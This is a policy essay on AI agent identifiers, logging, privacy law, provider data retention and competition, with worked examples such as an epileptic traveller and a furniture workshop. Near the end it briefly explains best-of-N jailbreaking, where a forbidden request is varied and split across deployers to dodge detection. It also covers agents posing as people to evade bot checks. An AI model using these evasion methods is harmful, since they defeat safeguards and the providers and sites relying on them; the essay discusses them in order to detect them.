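The usual way to make such shares is to hide the key in a curve. With *k* = 2, *n* = 3 and a key of 42, a random slope of 15 gives the line *f*(*x*) = 42 + 15*x*. The three parties receive *f*(1) = 57, *f*(2) = 72 and *f*(3) = 87. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read its value at zero, which is 42. One party alone has a single point, and a line through it can have any value at zero. For larger *k*, the line becomes a curve that takes *k* points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and remainder arithmetic, and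 the parties can decrypt the name together without assembling the key.

An investigator with fewer than *k* shares cannot recover the name, even with a court order or a minister's backing. This can also block a justified investigation. Suppose there are five holders, and each has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of being unreachable or having lost the key. A justified trace would succeed about 99% of the time if any three holders were enough, but only about 59% of the time if all five were needed. In a national system, someone would also have to issue the shares, replace them regularly and recover lost ones.

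Users have to trust that *k* holders will not collude. He and colleagues expect that a state would appoint the holders in practice, so their independence would depend on institutions rather than mathematics. That is likely but not inevitable. A threshold scheme could give shares to a court, a data protection authority and a bar association, whereas the Chinese split was based on which agencies already had the data.

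He and colleagues concede that a threshold design would resist abuse better than theirs. They did not build one because the ministry's service already returned a reference in place of a name, and a threshold would have meant re-engineering the national identity service. But that service can also return names to government agencies that the law authorises, and they describe the anonymous mode as an option they chose. So a legal authorisation and a change of settings could end the split, without a new system that anyone might notice.

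### Whom the user has more reason to fear

He and colleagues choose among these designs according to whether private firms or the state pose the greater threat to the person behind the agent. If private firms do, He and colleagues favour their own kind of design, which they call state escrow, because it removes the name from the parties most likely to exploit it. If the state does, they favour wallets, because escrow gives the state the power the person fears. The choice can also change depending on how serious the legal consequences of the agent's actions are and whether courts really constrain the authority that traces people. Where courts do not, He and colleagues conclude "do not deploy escrow here", even if private firms are the greater threat.

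The rule works for one person at a time. The workshop's owner fears suppliers who charge him more when his shelves are empty. A journalist in the same country, whose agent books trips to meet sources, fears the police. A national system has to serve both, and it can do so only if the journalist can stay out of it, which depends on how many services demand proof. The rule also doesn't clearly account for thresholds. If they resist abuse better, they look preferable for both the owner and the journalist wherever a country can afford to run them, and the choice between private firms and the state matters less.

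He and colleagues do not apply the last step to China. They say that the authorities there can lawfully compel both agencies, but leave it to legal specialists to judge whether the courts constrain those authorities. People who work for those agencies could hardly have published an unfavourable verdict, so the lack of one is not evidence either way.

They predict that countries whose courts constrain tracing will refuse tracing requests from countries whose courts do not, and that trade between agents will divide along that line. No agreements to recognise other countries' agent identities exist yet, so the prediction can't be tested yet.

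### One state, two agencies

The protection the split offers depends on whether one agency would refuse a demand that the other accepted. Suppose each would comply with an improper order one time in five. If they decided independently, both would comply one time in 25. That is slightly better than a scheme that needs any three of five equally compliant holders to cooperate, which would fail about one time in 17. If a single government can pressure all the holders at once, the chance of failure under either design is closer to one in five. Both Chinese agencies belong to the same state, and no technical control blocks improper or bulk orders.

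He and colleagues reply that compelling disclosure leaves a record. An official who wants a name has to obtain two orders from two bodies, and each body can log what it handed over, when, and under what authority. This is an obstacle to a corrupt officer acting alone, who could not get the name by quietly asking a friend at one agency.

The record is a much weaker check on the state. Nobody can combine the two logs into a full account of a trace, because whoever did so would hold both halves of the secret. The person traced is not told within the legal proceeding, and neither agency knows that a person was identified, since each dealt only with a code. He and colleagues explicitly withdraw any claim that every trace can be audited. This is more accurate than their statement, in a comparison with the European wallet, that their design "makes the compulsion path auditable".

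They would like an independent body with the power to demand both logs, regular reviews at which tracing powers could lapse, and published totals, partly to keep the powers from being used for minor matters. None of these is in place. Publishing totals would be the easiest first step, since comparing them requires no names. If the ministry resolved 900 of SIC's references in a year and SIC had surrendered only 600, someone would have to explain the other 300. If both totals were 600, that would show that the authorities had followed the procedure each time, but not whether they had good reason to.

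## New uses of the data and state surveillance

The Chinese design hides a person's name from businesses but does not limit what the records attached to that name contain. An agent's records can reveal more than records of a person's own browsing.

Flanagan's traveller, with some invented details, is an accountant in Leeds who has epilepsy. She asks her agent for a return flight to Munich on Thursday for a job interview, at no more than £250. She rules out overnight travel because lost sleep can bring on a seizure, and tells the agent to keep the trip out of her work calendar.

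| | Airline's record if she searches herself | Her agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Someone looked at flights to Munich | She has a job interview there on Thursday |
| Constraints | Results sorted by price | At most £250; no night travel, because of epilepsy |
| Rejected options | Pages opened and closed | The 5 a.m. departure, with the reason |
| Delegated choices | None | The agent may pay without asking; it may not touch her work calendar |

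A company that buys browsing data has to guess at people's goals and constraints, and it will often guess wrong, since most people who look up flights to Munich aren't going there for an interview. The agent's log contains the user's reason in her own words. Her spending limit is also sensitive, because an airline would have little reason to offer her a £180 fare if it knew the limit.

Search engines and email accounts also hold private information, and she might well have typed "flying with epilepsy" into Google, but her goal, her reasons, the options she turned down and the purchase are now together in one file at one company. Chan and colleagues argue in the visibility paper that if agents act for people in a wide range of activities, information about the agents may be information about the people. They add that agents may be easier to monitor than humans, because agents' activity passes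 through deployers, and that governments or deployers could abuse this.

### One identifier at many services

Websites began using cookies to combine their records. A cookie is a small file that a site stores in a browser and reads back on the next visit. Advertising companies placed their own cookies through thousands of sites, so one company could receive the same identifying code from a newspaper, a pharmacy and a travel agent, and join the three visits into a profile.

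A stable agent identifier would make this easier, because the agent gives every service the same string, with no need for an advertising company as intermediary. Suppose the traveller's agent gives the identifier `tripfinder-2.0:b41e07` to the airline, an online pharmacy and the recruiter's booking page. Anyone who pools their records can then link the pharmacy's record of her prescription and the recruiter's record of her interview to the passport name held by the airline.

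API tokens differ from service to service, so they provide no such common string. Chan and colleagues consider this a drawback, but it protects the traveller.

When a user's AI agent deals with both an airline and a pharmacy, its deployer could give each a different identifier. The two companies could then no longer match the user by identifier, but they also could not tell whether the same faulty agent was causing problems for both. The user can clear cookies from her own browser, but she would need the deployer to separate the identifiers. Her privacy would still depend on who can obtain the deployer's list of identifiers, and for what purpose.

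### How records acquire new uses

Function creep usually means using data or a system for purposes beyond those that justified it. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it more narrowly, as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Under this definition, a new use counts only if the system ends up doing a different kind of job. The change is hard to perceive because each step looks like a modest extension of the last, and people can contest it because the new job was never debated.

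Suppose the software firm behind the workshop's purchasing agent keeps logs to settle disputed orders. It then uses them to find faults, which few customers would mind. Later it uses them to estimate which customers are growing, and then it sells a score to lenders, who refuse the workshop a loan because its varnish orders have dropped. No single step was large, but records kept to settle disputes are now used to judge the workshop's credit.

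Logs are prone to function creep because the firm has already paid to collect the data, and using it for another purpose takes little more than a query. A contract that lets the firm use logs "to improve our services" rules out almost nothing. Koops also relates function creep to ratchet effects, in which a step is easier to take than to reverse. Jenkins and colleagues raise the same worry about an agent that guards household devices, since other parties with access to its data could use records made to protect the family for their own purposes.

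#### Social Security numbers

The US government introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to record workers' earnings for their pensions. In 1943 an executive order told federal agencies to use the number whenever they set up a new numbering system for people, partly to save money. The tax authority adopted it in the early 1960s, and banks began collecting it in the 1970s. Cards issued between 1946 and 1972 carried a notice that they were not for identification, but this did not prevent their use for that purpose. Congress restricted government demands for the number in 1974 but exempted systems that already relied on it.

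The comparison with the Social Security number fits some agent identifiers much better than others. An instance identifier that expires with each session is a poor tool for tracking anybody. A user identifier, or an agent identifier kept for years to build up a reputation, has the persistence that made the Social Security number so useful to other agencies.

#### Telephone records

American telephone companies kept records of who called whom, when and for how long to run their business. From 2006, secret court orders required some of them to give the National Security Agency (NSA) these records in bulk, every day. The orders allowed analysts to search only for numbers with a documented link to terrorism. In 2009 the government told the court that of 17,835 numbers on an automatic alert list, only 1,935 had passed that test. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2014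 that it had found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it, so this kind of expansion can be reversed.

Like the telephone records, agent records are held by a few companies for their own reasons, and an order is enough to put them to a new use. Agent logs are more dangerous because they also include content, which the telephone records did not. However, US law protects content more strictly. There is no public evidence of a government collecting agent logs in bulk.

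#### Location data

Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes so that users could look back at where they had been, is an even closer precedent. Police found that they could ask Google who had been near a crime. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google received its first such request, called a geofence warrant, in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Because the data already existed, each new request required only some paperwork from the police.

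### What the law allows

In the United States, constitutional privacy protection for data held by companies depends largely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend it to seven days of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. The Court reasoned that such records are far more revealing than a deposit slip, and that people do not really "share" them because modern life is hard to manage without a phone.

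In *Chatrie*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine justices went further, agreeing that obtaining even two hours of location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Police had used a geofence warrant to find a man who robbed a credit union in Virginia. The majority compared Location History with emails, documents and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

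The traveller's instructions to her agent seem to fall on the protected side of this line, because they are very revealing and she would think of them as hers. A prosecutor could answer that she deliberately typed them for a company's system to act on, much as the depositor in *Miller* handed his slips to the bank. The airline's record of her booking looks more like the deposit slip. Designers of identifiers should worry about this, because a visible ID leaves copies with every counterparty, where constitutional protection is probably weakest.

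The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), written in May, found no federal ruling on whether people can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. According to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, Pennsylvania's highest court held before *Chatrie* that users generally have no such expectation for unprotected Google searches. In February a federal judge in New York refused to treat a defendant's conversations with Claude as privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose such data to third parties, according to the law firm Akin Gump. That ruling concerned lawyer-client confidentiality, not police searches, but a prosecutor could make the same argument about an agent's log. According to Perkins Coie, panellists had argued instead that chatbot conversations are comprehensive and sensitive enough for *Carpenter*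 to protect them.

The Stored Communications Act fills part of the gap by requiring the government to obtain anything from a subpoena to a warrant, depending on the data. Under its policy for police requests, OpenAI (2025) releases account details only on a subpoena, court order or similar, and the text of conversations only on a warrant or its equivalent. It is less clear how a court would classify a list of the services an agent contacted. The traveller's list of a pharmacy, a recruiter and an airline would reveal most of her secret even without the text of her instructions.

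Police can also work backwards from a record to an unknown person. In September 2025 federal investigators knew a child-exploitation suspect only by an online username, but he had told an undercover officer that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had entered that prompt, which was unusual enough that it probably pointed to one person. A warrant for everyone whose agent looked for a flight to Munich on a given day would cover thousands of people. In 2024 one federal appeals court ruled geofence warrants invalid for a similar reason. An agent identifier could protect bystanders in such cases, because police who found one in the victim's records could request only that agent's log.

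The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, a company has to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the likely consequences and the safeguards. Using the traveller's log to fix a booking fault would very likely pass this test, while selling the line about her epilepsy to an insurer would fail it.

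The GDPR's purpose limitation rule restrains companies more than states, because legislatures can authorise uses of data that are incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. Such uses must be necessary and proportionate for aims such as preventing crime. Courts can also restrain states. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store everyone's traffic data for between six months and two years. A law that required deployers to log every agent's activity could face a similar challenge.

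### What companies report about government requests

OpenAI publishes counts of government requests for user data. "Non-content" requests are for information such as names, email addresses and payment details, while "content" requests are for what users typed and what the system produced.

| OpenAI, period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
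| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose about elevenfold, from 71 in the earliest of these periods, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, to 794 in the latest, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, and 146 of the 224 non-content requests, covering 307 accounts.

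Anthropic reports far fewer requests. It listed none for the first half of 2025. For the second half, its *Government Requests Report* lists two content requests, both of which led to disclosure, and 20 non-content requests, seven of which did. It also lists seven requests to preserve data while an agency sought legal authority to see it. Anthropic says it notifies affected users unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency.

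These numbers are tiny for services with so many users, and they show no sign of mass surveillance through ordinary legal channels. The growth could reflect more users, more crime involving chatbots, or police learning that they can ask. The counts do not separate agents' logs from ordinary chats, and they omit civil cases such as the newspapers' demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. National security requests appear only as ranges: 0–249 at OpenAI for the second half of 2025, and 0–99 at Anthropic for 2024, published after a year's delay. The figures also exclude requests to deployers, so if police asked the workshop's software firm for its logs, neither company's report would include the request.

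### Whether people behave differently when watched

Surveillance can do harm even if nobody reads the records, because people who expect to be watched may stop asking for things. Much of the evidence on such chilling effects comes from studies that use Snowden's disclosures of June 2013 as a natural experiment.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month just before the Snowden disclosures and fell to about 2.2 million within two months, a drop of roughly a quarter. The longer trend also turned from rising to falling. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had presumably drawn readers to such articles, so part of the drop may reflect fading interest. Page views also cannot show whether readers were frightened or had simply turned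 to other subjects.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had people rate search terms by how likely they were to get someone into trouble with the US government, then compared Google search data for the terms before and after June 2013. Searches for the riskiest terms fell, though in the United States the drop was only a few points on Google's hundred-point index. Because the study covered many terms, a single news story is less likely to explain the result, but the index measures relative popularity, not the number of searches.

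In the experiment *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might monitor their online activity, then asked all of them how willing they would be to respond to a Facebook post about US air strikes. The reminder mainly affected people who thought such monitoring was justified, making them less willing to speak when they believed most others disagreed with them. The finding is limited to one subgroup and one topic, and the experiment measured what people said they would do.

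*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) used data from Microsoft's services and found that people's interest in privacy rose briefly but their behaviour hardly changed. This is consistent with the earlier studies if people avoid a few subjects that feel dangerous and otherwise carry on as before.

None of this work concerns agents, and the effect could be larger or smaller for them. It could be smaller because people may forget that a log exists once the agent is working out of sight. If the traveller does remember, she may leave out her epilepsy, and the agent may then book the night flight she needed to avoid. Self-censorship can therefore make an agent's actions worse, whereas with a search engine it reduces the information she gets.

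### Which safeguards hold

The most reliable protection against later uses is not to hold the data. Proton VPN, a service that hides its users' network addresses, received 47 legally binding requests in the first half of 2026 and refused them all because it keeps no connection logs, CyberInsider (2026) reports. Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. But the police also lose a way to find suspects. Deployers could likewise leave the full log on the user's device and keep only its latest hash code, so that the user could not alter the log unnoticed. This would help an honest user in a dispute, but a fraudster would delete the log.

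Short retention periods limit how far back anyone can look, though a preservation request or a court order can suspend deletion. Warrants require a judge's approval before police see any data, but they work less well when a search starts with many people instead of a suspect. The *Chatrie* warrant provided for anonymised data first and names only at the third step, and Google eventually identified three people. But the supposedly anonymous data from the second step showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

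Published counts of data requests reveal a sudden increase. They would be more useful if they included the number of accounts searched as well as the number disclosed, because a single reverse warrant can cover thousands of people and still count as one request. Statutory limits on how data may be used do the most to prevent companies from gradually reusing it for other purposes, but the legislature can relax them.

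Supporters of official records can reasonably reply that private firms will hold much of this data anyway, under fewer limits. Police have used data from Google's Location History, which was not built for them, and US agencies have bought location data from brokers instead of seeking warrants. A public scheme can at least have stated purposes, be subject to the courts and, as in China's system, keep names from businesses. Where a deployer already stores everything, legal limits on its use of the logs would leave the traveller better off.

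The reply is weaker where the official rule creates the record. Some business customers pay model providers not to keep their text, and a general duty to log would remove that option. It would also put records from many firms into a common format, perhaps tied to verified names, which would make them easier to combine. If legislators impose such a duty, the same statute should limit reuse of the data, before other agencies build systems that depend on it.

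## What model providers learn about the businesses that build on them

A general duty to log would also shift power between the companies that process the workshop's orders. The software firm behind the purchasing agent has to send the owner's instructions, the stock list and the suppliers' price pages to a model provider, and many of its competitors use the same provider. The provider may therefore handle text from much of a trade, while each software firm handles only its own customers' share.

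| | Software firm (deployer) | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Its own, by name | The firms with accounts; their customers only where the text names them |
| Prompts and tool calls | Those of its own agents | Those of every agent that runs on its models |
| Outcomes | Whatever its agents' tools return, plus complaints | Whatever the firms' software sends back to the model, such as confirmation pages |
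| Supplier prices | Those its own agents looked up | Those that thousands of firms' agents looked up |
| The model itself | Its replies, the published documents and the firm's own tests | Training data, internal tests, planned changes and faults that other firms have met |

Suppose a new version of the model causes one duplicate order in every 10,000. A software firm whose agents place 2,000 orders a month would see the error about once every five months and would probably blame its own code. If 3,000 such firms used the model, the provider's traffic would contain about 600 cases a month. The provider could find the cause long before any of its customers knew the model had a fault.

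A model provider learns about the businesses that build on its models only if it looks at the text it handles for them. What it learns depends on how much of that text it keeps, who may open it and for what purpose, and contracts govern all of this.

### What the contracts let providers keep

OpenAI does not train its models on text sent through its API unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps prompts and replies in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or someone else from harm.

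Some customers get a stricter arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises these customers that it will not retain prompts or replies once it has processed a request, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines the term in much the same way. The promise covers less than its name suggests. Under OpenAI's terms, at least three kinds of data fall outside it:

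- **Data about use.** In its rules on where it stores data, OpenAI classes analytics, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customer content. It puts output templates, which developers write to make a model answer in fixed fields, in the same class. The purchasing firm's template might list supplier, quantity, unit price and approval limit, which is nearly a sketch of its product.
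- **Data that a service stores in order to work.** The parts of the API that OpenAI labels "agents", "conversations" and "files" can hold a customer's data until the customer deletes it, even if the customer has zero retention.
- **Data sent to other companies' tools.** Those companies' own policies apply to it.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for a particular model, after giving written notice. It may then store the text in encrypted form, closed to its staff unless the law requires otherwise. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead store the text that its software flags and have people read it.

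Anthropic went further in June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it began keeping all prompts and replies for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, for 30 days, even for customers with zero retention. No employee can read the text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it, for example after automated systems flag it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. Anthropic does not train on the text, but the rule overrode agreements that customers had already negotiated, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out.

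Deployers had to pass the rule on to their customers. GitHub (2026), whose Copilot coding assistant offers Claude models, left Fable 5 switched off until a customer's administrator accepted the data retention, and did the same with Fable 5.1 in September. The workshop's software firm would have faced a similar choice between using the newest model and keeping its promise to customers that nobody keeps their text. Large customers objected, and within three months Anthropic changed course, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic announced an alternative for businesses that cannot let it hold the records, to be introduced in phases from autumn 2026.

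### How a logging duty would widen the gap

Zero retention already has one narrow legal exception. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images flagged as such for review, even under a zero-retention contract. It keeps only the flagged images, so it learns almost nothing about the customer's business.

A law requiring providers to log agents' activity would override their data retention limits for all of that activity. Providers and their customers would not need to renegotiate contracts, because OpenAI's 30-day limit and Anthropic's already make exceptions for legal requirements. The software firm's agreement would therefore stay in force but protect very little.

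With identifiers, providers could learn more from the text they store. When Anthropic studied its customers' tool calls, it could not reliably group separate calls into one agent's session. If every call had to include an instance identifier, the provider could follow the workshop's agent from the stock list to the payment. If the provider had to record the user, it would also learn the workshop's name, which it doesn't need to know today.

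Model providers also learn about their customers when they report to regulators. To tell a regulator how many purchasing agents furniture makers use, the provider first has to sort its customers by trade. It keeps this detailed breakdown after reporting the total.

How much model providers learn about these businesses depends largely on which companies the law requires to keep records. The EU's logging rules for high-risk systems apply to both the software firm that makes a hiring agent and the employer that uses it. They don't clearly apply to a model provider that only sells access to its API, and legislators who want records of agents could keep it that way.

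### Product decisions and the Amazon precedent

There seems to be no public evidence that a model provider has studied a business customer's traffic to copy its product. But a provider could learn something useful without reading anyone's prompts. Anthropic published a study that used software to classify tool calls and found that nearly half concerned software engineering. A provider could use similar totals to decide which agent to sell next. The study isn't evidence that Anthropic plans products this way, and coding was an obvious market anyway.

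The closest precedent is Amazon, which runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there itself. In 2019 it told Congress that it did not use individual sellers' data to compete with them. In April 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, based on documents and interviews with former employees, that staff had looked up such data when developing Amazon's own-brand products, including an organiser for car boots. Amazon's rules allowed staff to use aggregated data, which by its definition included figures for a product with two sellers, even if one of them had made nearly all the sales. Amazon said that the conduct described would break its policies and opened an internal investigation.

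In November 2020 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's retail arm systematically relied on sellers' non-public data, such as orders, revenues and visits to their offers. Amazon disagreed, and the case ended in December 2022 with no finding that it had broken the law. Amazon made a binding commitment that neither employees nor automated tools would use the data in its retail business, and an independent trustee monitors compliance.

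Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act made this a general rule for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the Commission designates. A gatekeeper may not use non-public data that its business users or their customers generate on its service to compete with those business users. The rule covers aggregated data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from users' commercial activity, which closes the loophole in Amazon's definition.

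If the rule applied to a model provider, it would let the provider study purchasing agents' traffic to fix the duplicate orders but not to design a rival purchasing agent. The Act's list of regulated services, as adopted in 2022, includes cloud computing and virtual assistants but does not name AI models. Lawyers could argue that a model's API is a cloud service, but the Commission would still have to designate the provider as a gatekeeper before the rule applied.

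Breaches would also be hard to prove. If the provider launched an agent much like the software firm's, it could plausibly say that anyone might think of automating purchases.

### Self-preferencing

A provider could also favour its own agent over those its customers build, for example by giving it a new model weeks early or charging it less for computing. Those firms would notice only that they were losing customers.

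In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above competitors in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. For AI agents, a similar conflict of interest is still a forecast, made by Chan and colleagues in their 2024 visibility paper. They also note that a single agent may provide services overseen by different regulators, such as legal and financial advice. Each regulator could therefore miss a conflict of interest that spans those fields.

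### OpenAI and Cursor

A provider that competes with its customers can also threaten to stop supplying them. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was buying Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was a coding agent that could compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google.

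On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and supply no new models before then. It used a clause that let it cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company was not confident SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

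OpenAI did not mention usage data in its statement, and the dispute is not evidence that it misused Cursor's data. If anything, OpenAI was worried about what a rival could learn from its models. Whatever its motive, OpenAI sells its own coding agent, Codex, and could put a competing product on eleven weeks' notice. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own API accounts, IDC noted, and would then have been OpenAI's direct customers.

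Instead of cutting off the tool's access to its models, OpenAI extended it on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* found that almost nothing is known about them. Clubic also cites TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI did not want to abandon such a popular tool while trying to raise its revenue before a stock market listing.

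If the guess is right, Cursor's size protected it. The firm behind the workshop's agent has nothing similar to bargain with. A provider could also see from the firm's traffic how much of its product depended on one model, and so how large a price rise the firm would have to accept.

### What only the provider can see

The best argument for having model providers keep records is that a single deployer cannot see some kinds of abuse. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, 300 of them would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. An attacker who spread them across thirty firms' products would send each firm only ten strange requests, most of which the model would refuse, but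 the provider would receive all 300. Collusion is also hard for one deployer to detect because, as Chan and colleagues observe, it involves a group of agents and may be visible only when their prices move together.

This argument is strongest for attempts that never get beyond the model. Once a harm reaches the outside world, other parties can see it too. A payment company could spot a run of stolen cards no matter whose purchasing agent used them. And if someone splits an attack among three providers, none of them can see all of it.

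OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems to monitor for misuse without holding customers' text themselves. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers who combine it with zero retention must provide storage that they control. Anthropic's alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Anthropic's claim that this gives customers "complete privacy".

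An attack divided among thirty customers would then also be divided among thirty stores of records. Whether the provider could still recognise it would depend on what the signals contain. Thirty reports of "ten strange requests" might be enough to start an inquiry, but each might also look like harmless curiosity. Signals that disclose more about the requests are easier for the provider to match with one another, but they make the arrangement less private.

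### Who should hold the records

For ordinary disputes, such as the forty varnish orders, the software firm can keep the log. The firm may alter it, and a copy held by the provider is a good check against that. But the provider could also detect changes by storing only a fingerprint of each request and reply, without keeping the readable text. An investigator would get the text from the firm, recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the provider's. If the firm had deleted the text, the fingerprints would show only that something was missing, so in serious cases a third party might have to hold a copy.

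When providers hold the text, an internal firewall can keep it with the safety staff and away from the people who design and price products. Anthropic's approved reviewers and its log of their access are part of such a firewall. Amazon also had a policy, but it apparently failed because it let through data that counted as aggregated. An effective firewall would also cover usage statistics and output templates, and someone outside the company would inspect it, as the trustee does at Amazon.

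Reciprocal access means that deployers also get information from the provider. Article 6(10) of the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to give business users free access to the data that their use of the platform generates. Similar access would help the purchasing firm little, since it already has its prompts and replies. It would gain more from a monthly figure for duplicate orders across all firms that use the model, notice of changes to the model, and a record of each time somebody at the provider opened the firm's text. Eligible Anthropic customers can already get the last of these.

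A sensible law would combine these measures. Deployers would hold the ordinary logs, and providers would briefly keep text from the models whose misuse could do the most damage. A rule like Article 6(2) would forbid providers from using what they learn to compete with deployers, whichever company stores the records.

Small firms will benefit least from the storage options. Firms need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and Private Safety Processing adds technical requirements that a bank can meet more easily than a software firm with ten employees. The firm behind the workshop's agent will probably stay on the default terms, and the provider will hold its text for 30 days. For such firms, the firewall and the ban on competing use matter most.

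## Refusing service to unidentified agents

The firm behind the workshop's purchasing agent depends on suppliers' websites as much as on its model provider, because an agent that no supplier admits cannot buy anything. If enough suppliers turned away agents without IDs, deployers would have to issue IDs or lose customers, even if no law required them to. Chan and colleagues point to encrypted web connections as a precedent in their paper on IDs. No central authority enforced encryption, but most site owners adopted it after browsers began to warn users about sites without it.

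A service can apply this pressure at several strengths.

| Level | What the varnish supplier does | Effect on the forty orders | How an agent gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Accepts three orders an hour from any visitor without an ID | Three go through in the first hour | Spreads its orders over several accounts |
| Human check | Tests whether visitors are human and asks those who fail for an ID | The agent has to pass the test or identify itself | Passes the test |
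| Refusal | Takes agents' orders only with an ID | All forty may still arrive, but the supplier knows whom to call | Poses as a person |

The rate limit, which Chan and colleagues suggest for early trials, does the least harm. People rarely order varnish four times in an hour, so it hardly affects them.

Deployers need a reason to cooperate, and Chan and colleagues suggest two. Agents that present an ID could skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. Services could also require an ID for dedicated connections, which in 2024 worked much better for agents than clicking through web pages. The second incentive has weakened as agents have learned to use browsers, and Stein's download counts reflect this shift.

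Identifying an agent can also make it easier to turn away. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists automated visitors by name and what they may read. On 22 September 2026, Amazon's file disallowed 99 named agents from the entire site, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). The list included Google's shopping agent but not Meta's Muse, because Meta had published no name for it. If disguised agents can get into more shops than named ones, deployers who want customers have a reason to disguise theirs.

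### Telling agents from people

Muse runs an ordinary browser, and Meta says its browsing "will appear as your activity". Search Engine Journal notes that robots.txt could not enforce a refusal even if Muse had a published name. Amazon still blocked Muse twelve days after Muse launched, so a company with the staff to look for disguised agents can sometimes detect them. A varnish supplier has no such staff and would have to buy a test to check that visitors are human.

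Those tests are becoming less effective. Chan and colleagues already considered CAPTCHAs an interim measure in 2024. That year, researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their software solved every picture puzzle they tried from a widely used Google test. They also found that the test relied heavily on visitors' cookies and browsing history, so a person who clears her cookies looks more like a machine.

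Suppose, for illustration, that 8,000 people and 2,000 agents visit the supplier's site in a month. A test that stops 90% of the agents and wrongly stops 2% of the people will stop 1,960 visitors, 160 of them human. Agents then get better at passing as people, and the supplier makes the test stricter. It now stops only half of the agents but 10% of the people, so 800 of the 1,800 visitors it stops are human. Any test that tells two groups apart will make more mistakes about both as the groups become more alike.

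The 800 people have no agent ID to show, so the supplier will ask them for something else, such as a verified phone number or a passport scan. A rule meant for agents then becomes an identity check on customers. Chan and colleagues hope for "proof of personhood", which would show that a visitor is a unique human without revealing who they are. It would spare people the passport scan, but it would not keep agents out, because the workshop's owner could pass the check himself and hand the session to his agent.

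### Who bears the cost

Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents, and so have no deployer to issue an ID, could lose access to services or have to switch to a deployer. If the workshop's owner had to switch to buy varnish, he would be sending his stock list and prices to a company that currently sees neither.

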